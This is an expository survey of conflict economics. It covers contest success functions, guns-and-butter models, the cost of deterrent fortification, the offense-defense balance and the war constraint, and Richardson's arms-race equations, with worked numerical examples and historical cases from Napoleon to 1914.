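A more decisive contest increases the burden on equal rivals, but it reduces both the burden and the losses of a very large side facing a very small one, because a few guns are enough to make the small side's chances negligible. Hirshleifer likewise found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness is high enough. In this example, the decisiveness parameter m must reach about 3.7 before the small side's fraction falls back to its initial 1 percent.

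*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if m is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if m is below 1. The names fit when each side commits all its resources to the contest, because a side with twice as much then wins more than two thirds of the time if m is above 1. In a guns-and-butter model, the rich side keeps most of its resources for production, so the poor side can still narrow the gap when m is 2 or 3.

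The calculation so far treats both sides' guns as equally effective. The survey also includes a version of the formula that favors one side even when their guns are equal, which can represent an attacker who needs fewer guns for the same effect. Suppose each of the small side's guns counts for ten of the large side's, with m at 1. The large side then spends about 23 units on guns, and the small side takes about 30 percent of a pot of 76. If each of the large side's guns counts for ten instead, the large side spends about 3 units and loses about 3 percent of the pot.

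The 30 percent loss is much worse than the burden formula alone suggests. By that formula, at a cost-exchange ratio of 10, the large side could cancel the small side's entire budget for about 10 percent of its own output. But in the contest model, the large side can only reduce the small side's chance of winning by buying more guns, never eliminate it, and the prize is always everything the large side has produced.

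### When only part of the output is at stake

Few attackers can take everything a rival produces. Grain in a barn is easier to steal than a surgeon's skill. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a variant in which the two sides contest land but each keeps control of its own workers. The standard model can also be used to work out what happens if only part of the output can be seized.

Suppose attackers can seize only a fraction s of each side's output, and each side keeps the rest of what it produced. If m is 1, equal rivals then each spend a fraction s/2 of their resources on guns. When a quarter of output is at stake, each spends 12.5 percent, compared with 50 percent when all of it is.

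In the contest of 99 against 1, the large side then spends 4 units on guns instead of 9. It wins four fifths of the contested quarter and keeps all of its secure output. The small side still spends its whole unit on guns, and its share of consumption falls from 10 percent to 5. Protecting three quarters of output from seizure only halves the small side's share, partly because the large side buys fewer guns when it is safer and so loses a larger fraction of what is still exposed.

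It therefore matters how much of a group's wealth an attacker could use after taking it. But the model counts only goods that change hands, so it leaves out destruction and threats.

### How productivity can cost power

In the guns-and-butter model, a side that becomes better at producing goods can become weaker, whereas in an ordinary market it would become richer. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, m is 1, and they are equally good at making guns, but side 1 produces four units of goods from each unit of resources while side 2 produces only one.

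A gun then costs side 1 four units of goods and costs side 2 only one. The survey's formula for the ratio of their guns is

G₂ / G₁ = (β₁ / β₂)^(1/(m + 1))

where β is each side's productivity. With a productivity ratio of 4 and m at 1, the answer is the square root of 4, so side 2 buys twice as many guns. It buys about 83 and side 1 buys about 42. Side 1 produces 233 of the 250 units in the pot, but it expects to receive only a third of them, or 83. With secure property it could have consumed 400, and side 2 could have consumed 100. Side 2 expects 167.

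Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect this result to history. For much of it, the richest people were kings, lords, knights and warriors, who owed their living to their ability to use force.

The result depends on side 1 being better only at making useful goods. If it were also four times as good at making guns, it would be in the same position as a side with 400 units of resources facing one with 100. The poorer side would put everything into guns, while side 1 would make about 124 units of them and receive about 55 percent of the output. A technology that helps farms and arms factories equally therefore affects power quite differently from one that helps only farms.

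### Ratios and differences

Under the ratio formula, a side with no guns loses everything to a rival with even one. Peace without arms is impossible because, if both sides were unarmed, either could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent by buying the smallest possible weapon.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw, since countries do sometimes live in peace or surrender without a fight. Even a victor that meets no resistance has to find the spoils and carry them away, so a side that gives up rarely loses everything. He proposed a formula in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' arms:

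p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k measures how much each extra gun matters. Having 20 guns against 10 gives the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000 under the ratio formula, and the same odds as 1,010 against 1,000 under the difference formula.

In one of his examples, two players compete for a fixed prize of 100 and k is 0.04. If neither has any guns, the first gun raises a player's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. That is worth 1 unit, which is what the gun costs, and the next gun is worth slightly less. Neither player gains by arming, so both can stay unarmed and expect 50 each. With the ratio formula and m at 1, each player would spend 25 on guns and expect a net 25.

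In his second example, one player surrenders. The prize is now worth 400 to the first player and 100 to the second. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still keeps 6.7 percent of the prize. The second does better to submit because getting back to even odds would mean also spending 66, for a gain of only about 43.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit battles on open, uniform ground where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working. The difference formula should fit better where the loser can hide, information is poor, or the winner becomes tired or distracted. Extra forces are most valuable under the difference formula when the two sides are evenly matched, and under the ratio formula with m at 2 when a side has only 58 percent as many guns as its rival.

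The difference formula allows peace but does not guarantee it. In his examples the prize is fixed, but in the guns-and-butter model it grows with the two sides' resources. If equal rivals have 100 units each, the difference formula leaves them unarmed when k is 0.01 or less. At k = 0.02 each spends 50, as in the ratio model, and at k = 0.04 each spends 75. With k fixed, two poor rivals might live in peace and then start to arm once they had more worth taking. Ewerhart, an economist at the University of Zurich, also studied such contests and found that advances in weapons more often drive conflict than resolve it.

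When one side has 99 units and the other has 1, the result under the new formula depends on k. If k is 0.04, the small side puts its unit into guns and takes about 32 percent of the output. If k is 0.5, it takes about 2 percent. When k is low, the large side can add many guns without improving its odds much, so most of its advantage in resources is wasted. The 10 percent from the ratio formula is therefore one of many possible results, and which is closest to the truth depends on how arms turn into success in the conflict at hand.

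### What battles and experiments show

Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2007 that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, although economists routinely estimate ordinary production functions. In related work, *On the Production of Victory* (2002) used battles from 1600 to 1973 to study what determines success in combat. Hirshleifer cited T. N. Dupuy's research on fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which extra forces brought the largest gains near equal strength, as the difference formula predicts. The largest gains came slightly away from exact equality, which Dupuy attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units.

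Economists have since fitted both formulas to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, but historical records are a poor sample for this purpose. Commanders who expect to lose often retreat or surrender, so lopsided battles may be missing from the records. Troop numbers are also a weak measure of how much each side spent.

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, treat military capacity as something each side produces from economic inputs. A low estimate of m could then mean that money buys little fighting strength, or that fighting strength does little to decide who wins. A defender would need to respond differently in each case.

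Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, avoided the problems with historical data by using virtual worlds, where players spend resources on battles and the computer keeps a full record. They compared four kinds of contest success function, including the ratio and difference forms. Their data on spending and victory are much cleaner, but players who lose a virtual fleet are not risking their lives or their country, so the estimates may not carry over to real wars.

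Laboratory experiments can test whether people arm as much as the models predict when they know the contest success function. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments in which 279 people divided their resources between production and conflict. Their choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, in which the group earns more. The results also supported the paradox of power.

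People drifted somewhat toward cooperation. The drift was stronger when they kept the same partner throughout than when partners changed every round, and stronger by the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. Durham and colleagues suggest that people were learning to cooperate. Long-standing rivals might therefore spend somewhat less than the model predicts, although even the fixed partners stayed fairly close to its predictions.

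Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, found a departure in the opposite direction. In their experiment, people chose between production and protection, then bargained over what they had produced, with a winner-take-all contest if they failed to agree. Most of them spent more on preparing for the contest than they should have in theory. Many then compromised even when fighting would have earned them more, so they gave up production for extra arms they didn't use.

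*War and conflict in economics*, a survey by Kimbrough, Laughren and Sheremeta (2020), concludes that laboratory and field evidence in many cases confirms these models' basic implications but also raises important challenges to them. The evidence is better for the direction of the effects than for their size. It is reasonable to expect that insecure property leads people to arm and that poorer rivals devote more of their resources to arms. There is much less reason to trust a particular value of m, which matters because raising m from 1 to 3 in the contest of 99 against 1 cuts the small side's fraction from 10 percent to 1.4 percent.

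## How much defense is enough to prevent attack

In the standard guns-and-butter model, a gun both protects its owner's goods and helps to take a rival's. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications, which can only protect, and let people put resources into either or both. They focus on the possibility of a *nonaggressive equilibrium*, in which nobody puts resources into offensive weapons and all property is fully secure, though people may still build fortifications.

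Adequate defense in this section means enough to make attack unprofitable, not just enough to keep losses tolerable.

### Why the defender has to move first

Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, describes two people who each have a claim to some resources and a limited amount of time. Each divides this time between producing goods, defending their own claim and challenging the other's. The fraction of a claim that its owner keeps is

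1 / (1 + t × g/h)

where h is the owner's effort on defense, g is the rival's effort on attack, and t is the effectiveness of attack. At t = 0.5, an hour of attack counts for half as much as an hour of defense.

If both people choose at the same moment, neither claim can be fully secure. If neither planned to attack, neither would defend, and the smallest effort would then capture a whole claim. Both therefore end up attacking and defending. At t = 0.5, each keeps two thirds of their own claim and takes a third of the other's, so both finish with the same amount of resources they started with. If time and resources matter equally in production, each spends about 31 percent of their time on attack and defense.

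The outcome can change if people build their defenses first and cannot take them down. A would-be attacker then sees the defenses before deciding whether to attack, so the owner can build just enough to make an attack not worth the effort. Grossman notes that this works if attack is ineffective enough, and cites his paper with Kim as an example. He thinks it could explain why everyone takes some precautions against theft while relatively few people rob or burgle, and why some nations defend their own territory without challenging anyone else's.

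By the same reasoning, a defense that nobody can see will not deter anyone, even if it would stop an attack. Guards also deter less than walls if attackers expect the guards' employer to send them home to save money.

### What a sufficient wall costs

A simplified, one-sided version of the model shows how much it costs to deter every attack. It is not Grossman and Kim's own model, because here only the defender has anything to steal and only the attacker buys weapons. The defender has R units of resources, spends H of them on fortification and turns the rest into R − H units of goods. The attacker sees the wall, spends G on weapons and seizes a fraction

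tG / (H + tG)

of the goods.

The first unit the attacker spends is the most profitable. When G is very small, the fraction seized is close to tG/H, so the first unit brings in about t(R − H)/H units of goods. If this is no more than the one unit spent, which happens when H is at least t(R − H), the attacker should spend nothing. The smallest H that prevents attack is therefore tR/(1 + t), a defense burden of t/(1 + t).

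For a defender with 100 units, the figures are:

| Effectiveness of attack (t) | Wall that stops all attacks | Goods left behind that wall | Most the defender can keep with any wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 35 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 25 |

As long as t is below 1, the defender does best to build a wall big enough to prevent attack. Suppose t is 0.5 and the defender builds a wall of 10 units instead of 33. The defender saves 23 units, but the attacker now gains by spending about 22 units on an attack and seizes more than half of the 90 units behind the wall. The defender keeps 42 units instead of 67.

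When t is above 1, a defender keeps more by building less than the full wall. If the attacker responds as profitably as it can, the defender keeps the square root of H(R − H)/t, which is largest when H is half of R. At t = 4, a defender with 100 units should therefore spend 50 on its wall. It will lose half of the other 50 and keep 25, whereas a wall that stopped all attacks would leave it only 20. The defender could still prevent attack, but if it cares only about its own consumption, it will choose the smaller wall and accept some theft.

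### When the attacker's wealth matters

The amount of defense needed to prevent attack entirely depends on how effective attack is and how much there is to steal. It does not depend on the attacker's wealth, because the first unit spent on weapons brings a rich attacker no more than it brings a poor one. In the burden formula, the defender's spending grows with the attacker's, but here the attacker spends only if it expects a profit. This level of defense would not stop an attacker willing to lose money to destroy the defender.

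The same wall can also deter any number of raiders if it stands between all of them and the goods, because each raider would lose money on the first unit spent on attacking. Dividing the goods among twenty granaries does not raise the total cost, because each granary holds a twentieth of the goods and needs only a twentieth of the fortification. The guard posts in the earlier valley example were more expensive to multiply because each post cost the same however little it guarded.

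A very poor attacker is an exception because it may lack the resources to exploit a low wall. For example, if one side has 99 units, the other has 1, and t is 0.5, full prevention would use 33 of the large side's units and leave it with 66. If the large side instead builds a wall of only 6.6 units, the small side will put its single unit into weapons and take about 6.6 units of goods, but the large side will still have about 86.

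This is a good choice if the large side wants to consume as much as possible, but not if it wants to keep its share. Behind the full wall it has 66 units and the small side has 1, so its share is 98.5 percent. Behind the low wall its share is 93 percent. If t were 0.1, the choice would matter less. Full prevention would take 9 units and preserve a share of about 99 percent, while the wall that reduces consumption least would take 3 units and preserve a share of about 97 percent.

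### Penalties can replace part of the wall

Grossman lists several other reasons why property might be secure. An attack might require a fixed amount of resources, whatever its size. Laws or norms might add to the protection that owners provide for themselves. People who expect to deal with each other repeatedly might be able to make credible promises to leave each other's property alone.

Adding a fixed cost of raiding to the one-sided version reduces the fortification needed to prevent attack. Suppose R is 100, t is 0.5, and every raid costs the raider an extra 5 units, perhaps as the expected cost of punishment. Small raids are then never worthwhile, so the defender needs only enough fortification to make larger raids unprofitable. That takes about 22 units, compared with 33 without the penalty. The defender saves about 11 units, although somebody has to pay for the courts or police that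 impose the penalty.

Grossman doubts that large fixed costs are common enough to explain all secure property, and he points out that property is sometimes secure without strong institutions or repeated dealings. This is partly why he finds deterrence a useful explanation.

### When both sides can attack

States usually buy forces that can attack as well as defend, and they face the same rivals year after year. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to attack and how to divide their resources between military power and things they value for their own sake. Powell gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which neither state ever attacks. He also shows that one pair of peaceful outcomes is better for both states than any other peaceful equilibrium.

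Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, added disputed issues, such as a border or access to a waterway, that states settle partly according to how well armed they are. Each state then has a reason to buy arms even if it expects no war. Two states can agree to limit their arms, but only down to the minimum that deters attack, a limit Fearon calls the *war constraint*. Below that level, one of them would do better by arming quickly and attacking, so a treaty cannot reduce arms to zero. Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, considers why even peaceful settlements rarely leave the new border unfortified. A settlement lasts only if each side's promise not to attack is credible, and fortifications can help make it credible.

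Fearon regards the arms that states buy to stay at peace as a cost of *anarchy*, the absence of any authority above them. In the usual account of the *security dilemma*, peaceful states arm because they cannot be sure that their rivals are peaceful too. In Fearon's model, states can spend heavily even without this uncertainty. Spending on deterrence leaves a state with less to enjoy in peacetime, which makes war more tempting. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, and buying them makes peace less attractive to the rival as well.

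### A worked example of the war constraint

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, extends Fearon's model with an explicit formula for the chance of victory, which has the same form as the wall formula. An attacker with A units of arms beats a defender with D units with probability tA/(tA + D). For an even chance of winning, the attacker needs as many arms as the defender when t = 1 and three times as many when t = 1/3.

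Their equations can be applied to an example with illustrative numbers. Two identical states each produce 100 units a year and split disputed issues worth another 20 units a year, so each gets 10. If they fight, the loser gets nothing from then on, while the winner gets all 20 units and needs no more arms. The winner values the loser's territory at 50 units a year, and the war costs it the equivalent of 30 units a year forever. Both states value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so a permanent income is worth ten times its yearly amount.

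If each state spends D units a year on arms, peace is worth 10 × (110 − D) to it. A state that breaks the peace does best to put all 100 of its units into arms for one year. Victory is worth 1,250 units. Peace therefore holds if

10 × (110 − D) ≥ 1,250 × 100t / (100t + D)

At t = 0.4, the two sides of this expression are equal when D is 10. Peace is then worth 1,000 to each state. An attacker would have an 80 percent chance of winning 1,250, which is also worth 1,000, so it gains nothing by attacking.

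The last column of the table below shows the arms that would be enough to prevent attack if their cost did not reduce the value of peace. The difference between the two columns is the effect of Fearon's feedback loop.

| Effectiveness of attack (t) | Arms each state needs for peace | Arms needed without the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
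| 0.5 | 17.8 | 6.8 |

The feedback makes little difference when defense is strong, but at t = 0.5 it more than doubles the spending needed to prevent attack. Above about t = 0.53, no amount of arms is enough to keep the peace. At that threshold, the defender still has an advantage of almost two to one, and each state spends about 28 percent of its output on arms. Spending more would make peace less attractive faster than it would make attack less likely to succeed.

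These thresholds depend heavily on how much the winner loses in a war. If the winner lost 40 units a year instead of 30, the arms needed at t = 0.5 would fall from 17.8 to about 5. If it lost more than 55, attacking would leave it worse off even if victory were certain. Bressler and colleagues call this the *Pyrrhic victory condition* and suggest that nuclear weapons may have created it for many countries. As long as it holds, new weapons that favor the attacker, including cyberweapons and weapons that use AI, do not make attack worthwhile. Effective missile defenses would weaken this protection.

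Peace is harder to keep when states care more about the future, because a state pays to prepare for war in a single year but keeps the gains forever if it wins. If the states valued each year's income at 95 percent of the previous year's, they would need 17 units of arms at t = 0.4 instead of 10, and at t = 0.5 peace would fail. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach a similar conclusion about settlements.

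In Fearon's and Powell's models, states choose their arms afresh each year, but real weapons last. In the draft paper *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) lets arms accumulate and finds that two equal states may build up until neither can gain enough from a single year of extra arming, and then stop.

### Four situations two states can be in

Bressler and colleagues begin with a simpler version in which the states' arms are fixed and each state decides only whether to attack. The result depends on whether a state gains by attacking a peaceful rival and on which side has the advantage once fighting starts.

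| | Attacking a peaceful rival does not pay | Attacking a peaceful rival pays |
|---|---|---|
| Defense has the advantage | *Stable deterrence*: neither state attacks, whatever it expects the other to do | *Rope-a-dope*: each state would attack a passive rival but would rather be attacked by an active one |
| Offense has the advantage | *Security dilemma*: both prefer peace, but a state that expects an attack wants to attack too | *Offensive war*: both attack |

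In his 1974 fight against George Foreman, Muhammad Ali used a tactic called "rope-a-dope", leaning on the ropes and letting Foreman wear himself out with punches. The German general Erich von Falkenhayn had a similar idea at Verdun in 1916. He planned to seize high ground that the French would feel obliged to retake, and destroy their counterattacks with artillery. The fighting lasted most of a year, and the two sides had similar numbers of casualties.

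In this fixed-arms version, peace is the only outcome if defense has a large enough advantage, and war is the only outcome if offense does, unless the Pyrrhic victory condition holds. This result, the paper's Proposition 1, agrees with most earlier work on the offense-defense balance.

### Why the middle may be worst

Their other results concern welfare, which they measure as the combined present value of what both states receive. Proposition 2 applies to states that value the future as much as the present. As offense grows stronger, these states need more arms to deter attack, so their welfare falls while peace lasts. Once war becomes unavoidable, they put everything into arms, since any improvement in their chances is worth more than one year's consumption. A further shift toward offense cannot make them spend more, so their welfare stays level.

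In Proposition 3, states care enough about the present to hold some resources back from a war. Their welfare then falls as offense becomes stronger, reaches its lowest point when neither offense nor defense has the advantage, and rises again. Extra arms are most useful when the balance is even, so states spend the most on them there. In the paper's formula, a state that starts level with its rival and adds 1 percent to its arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points when the balance is even (t = 1). At t = 10 it gains only 0.08 points, because the result depends mostly on who is attacking, so states spend less on the war and consume more.

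The same expression, t/(1 + t)², determines how much time people waste in Grossman's model of two claims. At t = 0.1, each person's claim is 91 percent secure, and attack and defense together take 14 percent of their time. At t = 1, claims are 50 percent secure, and attack and defense take a third of their time. The formula would give less waste above t = 1, but Grossman excludes those values because they lead to the odd result that a person could gain by giving a claim to the rival and then attacking it. This pattern may be one reason why Grossman and Kim describe the relation between welfare and the security of property as complex. A modest improvement in security can lead people to fight harder over property.

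For Proposition 4, Bressler and colleagues divide a war into a series of operations, each of which costs k. Each operation has a probability of 1/(t + 1) of ending in stalemate, which prolongs the war, so the expected cost of the war is k(t + 1)/t. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its derivation and description support this version.) The expected cost is 11k if defense has a tenfold advantage (t = 0.1), 2k if the balance is even (t = 1), and 1.1k if offense has a tenfold advantage (t = 10). Because wars become shorter as offense gets stronger, welfare is U-shaped even for perfectly patient states.

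According to Proposition 5, a sudden, large shift toward offense can make states better off in total by moving them from a heavily armed peace to a quick war. The winner no longer has a rival, so nobody has to spend on deterrence again. Strong defense still comes first in the paper's ranking because it allows peace with little military spending, followed by strong offense and then an even balance.

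### What the historical cases support

Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the claim about the size of wars. In central Europe his troops could live off rich farmland and reach enemy capitals quickly. He invaded Austria with 210,000 men and defeated it in just over two months. He attacked Prussia with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and much larger, so he spent half of 1812 preparing supplies and assembled an army of 685,000. Most of them died, deserted or became prisoners.

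This fits the prediction that an attacker builds a larger force when offense has less of an advantage. But Russia was also a bigger opponent, and an army that must guard long supply lines needs more men whatever its odds in battle. We can't distinguish between these explanations using this case.

Japan and China are the examples for Proposition 5. For more than a century after 1467, Japan was divided among hundreds of warlords who had trouble keeping an army together or capturing castles. Permanent armies and siege cannons then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country by about 1600, and a long peace followed. In China, siege engines and large professional armies helped the ruler of Qin conquer his rivals between 230 and 221 BC, after two and a half centuries of war.

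In both cases, though, conquest did not immediately end the need for arms. Toyotomi Hideyoshi had unified Japan by 1590 and sent his armies into Korea two years later. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after its victory, and another civil war followed before the Han dynasty brought a more lasting peace. The model leaves out such events because, under its assumptions, nobody is left to fight once the loser is gone.

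### When peace itself becomes a reason for war

Hideyoshi may also have invaded Korea partly because peace was expensive. He had an army of around 250,000 experienced soldiers and no enemies left in Japan. Keeping the army idle would have been costly, and disbanding it was difficult because he had won over many warlords by promising them the rewards of future conquests. The war lasted six years and killed hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions.

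Bressler and colleagues find the same pressure in Nazi Germany, where military spending rose from 1 percent of national output in 1933 to 20 percent by 1938. Many cities were rationing butter and meat by 1935. Friedrich Fromm, who ran the army's central administrative office, warned that completing rearmament without a war would leave a large arms industry with too few orders, and that converting it to civilian production would be painful. The historian Adam Tooze concludes that war had become the logical consequence of these preparations.

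Both cases suggest that heavy military spending can make a later decision for peace harder to carry out, but neither shows that the cost of peace was enough by itself to cause war. Hitler was rearming to conquer territory, and Hideyoshi wanted to subdue China as well as Korea. In the worked example, the arms burden reduces what a state would lose by giving up peace, because a state that wins a final war can stop paying it. This happens even though the burden neither provokes anyone nor reveals hostile intentions.

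### Limits of the U-shape

In a U-shape, welfare eventually rises again but may not recover everything it lost. In the worked example, the two states' combined welfare is about 1,630 just before peace fails. A war in which both put everything into arms reduces it to 1,250. Even an overwhelming offensive advantage could raise this only to 1,450, by saving the 200 units they would otherwise have spent on weapons. War is therefore always worse than the most expensive peace in this example.

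The answer changes if conquest is more rewarding. If the winner values the loser's territory at the full 100 units a year and war costs it nothing, peace fails at a lower value of t, about 0.22. Combined welfare at that point is around 1,320, while war is worth at least 2,000. Whether strong offense ranks second therefore depends on how much a conqueror can use of what it takes and how much fighting destroys.

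This measure of welfare also assigns nothing to the defeated state. The territory counts only for its value to the winner, and the people who live there are not counted separately. The combined total therefore offers little reassurance to a group that wants to keep its share. Two equal states each hold half in peace, and each can expect half on average before a war, but afterward one has everything and the other has been eliminated.

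Bressler and colleagues give both states the same resources, preferences and effectiveness of attack. They say their three main mechanisms would still operate if offense favored one state more than the other, although the analysis would be much more complicated. They do not work out what happens when one side is much richer, so their results do not directly apply to a contest of 99 against 1.

Adding a third state could change the results in either direction. The third state might join the weaker side and make conquest harder, or wait and attack whichever side won. In the model, the value of victory depends on never needing arms again, so either possibility reduces it. States might also join a federation and save the cost of deterring each other without fighting. Alexander Hamilton and John Jay used this argument for the union of the American states, warning that separate countries would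 have to maintain standing armies against one another. The authors agree that federation is better than conquest but note that states often cannot trust one another to share power afterward.

Leaders may also misjudge the balance. Japan wrongly expected a quick victory in Korea in 1592, as did Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980. Even a small error can make an attack look worthwhile. In the worked example, 10 units of arms are just enough to keep the peace at t = 0.4. If one leader believes t is 0.5, an attack appears to be worth 1,042 units and peace only 1,000. To deter that leader, the other state would need 17.8 units of arms, 7.8 more than if the leader knew the true value of t.

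The true balance can also change during a war. Allied offensives on the Western Front in 1915 gained almost nothing, but by 1918 tanks and better artillery tactics had made attacks far more successful. In the Soviet Union, the change favored the defender. After losing about four million men in the second half of 1941, the Soviet army learned to retreat before German forces could surround it and to build defenses in several layers. It had time to learn because Moscow was far from the border. France, whose capital was much closer to the German advance in 1940, was defeated before it could adapt.

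## Arms races: how spending answers spending

Rivals that face each other for decades keep adjusting their arms in response to each other's budgets. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, began writing equations to describe this process while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He first published them in 1919, but Smith (2020) writes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that they reached a wide audience only through a book published in 1960, after his death.

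### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the amounts that two states spend on arms each year. Richardson supposed that

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a state's spending rises. In the first equation, a is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, and m is *fatigue*, or how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The last term, g, is *grievance*, which pushes spending up even if the rival has no arms. The letters b, n and h are the corresponding terms for the second state. Richardson's m is unrelated to the m that measures decisiveness in a contest success function.

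Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides are zero, so that x = (ay + g)/m and y = (bx + h)/n. Substituting one into the other gives the resting point:

x = (ah + ng) / (mn − ab)

y = (bg + mh) / (mn − ab)

Spending settles there only if mn is greater than ab. If the first state raises its spending by one unit, its rival will eventually want to spend b/n units more, and the first state will respond by wanting a/m times that, or ab/mn units more. Each round of reactions is therefore ab/mn times the size of the last, so the race dies down if ab/mn is less than one and escalates if it is more than one.

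Suppose both states have an output of 200, fatigue of 2 and grievance of 10.

| Reaction (a and b) | Spending where each side settles | Defense burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 10% |
| 1.8 | 50 | 25% |
| 1.9 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | No resting point | Rises without end |

Near the threshold, rivals that react slightly more strongly to each other spend much more. Their spending also takes longer to settle. With a reaction of 1, two equal rivals close half the gap to their final spending level in about eight months, but with a reaction of 1.8 this takes three and a half years. An observer in the early years of a race might not be able to tell whether spending would ever level off.

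Disarmament alone doesn't last in this model. If both states scrapped all their weapons, their grievances would make spending rise again at once, and it would return to the same level. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, explains that lasting peace requires removing both grievances as well as the weapons. Richardson called this "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction".

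Goodwill may not be enough to prevent an arms race. With reactions of 2.2 and grievances of −10, each state would disarm if the other had no weapons, but spending of 50 each is a tipping point. If both start at 40 they disarm, but if both start at 60 they arm faster and faster, although neither has any quarrel with the other.

### The security dilemma

This last case is an extreme form of the security dilemma, since two peaceful states arm against each other and may both end up less safe. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness for aggressive intentions or, in terms of his equations, large reactions (a and b) for large grievances (g and h).

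Fear of this kind was common before 1914. Brose (2014) argues in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* that German fear of Russian arms and British fear of the German fleet contributed greatly to the outbreak and spread of the First World War. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou describe a smaller case from the same years. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later, so the Greek prime minister and a senior officer began to consider attacking before the Ottoman ships came. The world war then broke out, and Britain took the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

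Arms that can only defend can limit an arms race, because a neighbor has no reason to fear them. If half of each state's arms are fixed fortifications and its rival reacts only to the other half, a reaction of 1.8 has the effect of 0.9, and spending settles at about 9 instead of 50.

This works only if the fortifications don't indirectly help with an attack. A line of forts can free soldiers to invade somewhere else, and a missile shield can let its owner strike without fearing retaliation. The rival also has to recognize the arms as defensive. Nioutsikos and colleagues note that scholars have made no breakthrough in classifying weapon systems as defensive or offensive, and governments assessing a rival's weapons face the same difficulty.

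Fortifications do nothing to calm a rival who wants to attack. Smith mentions the old arms race between castle design and siege weapons, which continued even though one side's arms were mostly defensive.

### When one side is poorer or its arms are cheaper

Richardson's equations can also describe unequal rivals. If x and y now measure arms by their military effect, and fatigue comes entirely from the cost of those arms, then a state whose arms cost half as much has half as much fatigue for each unit.

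With reactions of 1, both states settle at 10 units. If the second state's arms become half as expensive, its fatigue falls from 2 to 1, and the resting point moves to 20 units for the first state and 30 for the second. The cheaper weapons raise spending on both sides, from 10 to 20 for the first state and from 10 to 15 for the second. With reactions of 1.8, a 19 percent price cut on one side is enough to remove the resting point.

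A small economy has the opposite effect if it makes a state tire sooner. Suppose the second state has an output of 100 instead of 200, and this doubles its fatigue to 4. With reactions of 1.8, the richer state settles at about 12 units and the poorer at about 8. The burdens are similar, at 6 and 8 percent of output, but the poorer state has a third fewer arms.

If the poorer state insists on keeping up, its fatigue stays at 2 and both states spend 50. That is 50 percent of its output, compared with 25 percent of its rival's. It produces a third of the two states' combined output but has only a quarter of what is left after arms spending.

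In a race with no resting point, the poorer state reaches its spending limit first. Suppose reactions are 2.2, both states start with no arms, and neither can spend more than 40 percent of its output. After about three years each is spending 40 units, which is the poorer state's limit. The richer state keeps reacting, but because the poorer state's spending has stopped rising, its own levels off at 49. The poorer state ends up spending 40 percent of its output on arms and the richer state about 25 percent. Of the combined output left after arms spending, the poorer state has 28 percent.

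If the richer state's economy is ten times larger instead of twice, it settles at about 14 units, a burden of only 7 percent, while its rival's burden is still 40 percent. This is the theory behind the idea that a state can win an arms race by exhausting its rival, which people often apply to the Soviet Union. The exhausted side isn't helpless, though, since it still has 45 percent of the arms in the first example.

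Cheap weapons can reverse the order in which the two states reach their spending limits. If the richer state's economy is twice as large but its arms cost four times as much, it reaches its limit first, after a little over two years, when the poorer state is spending only about 28 percent of its output.

More rivals make a race harder to stop. Smith notes that three states can be unstable as a group even if every pair of them would be stable. With reactions of 1.2, for example, any two would settle at 12.5 each. If a third joins and each reacts to both of the others, each state's total reaction is 2.4, which is more than the fatigue of 2, so spending never settles.

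### Richardson's test on the years before 1914

Richardson tested his equations on the defense budgets of France and Russia, allied on one side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The lecture notes give his figures, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Total above 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
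| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

He assumed that the two alliances had equal reactions and equal fatigue, so he could add the two equations together. The yearly increase in total spending should then plot as a straight line against the total. His four yearly increases fell very close to such a line, which had a slope of 0.73 and reached zero at a total of about 195 million pounds. The last column shows that the amount above 195 million roughly doubled every year.

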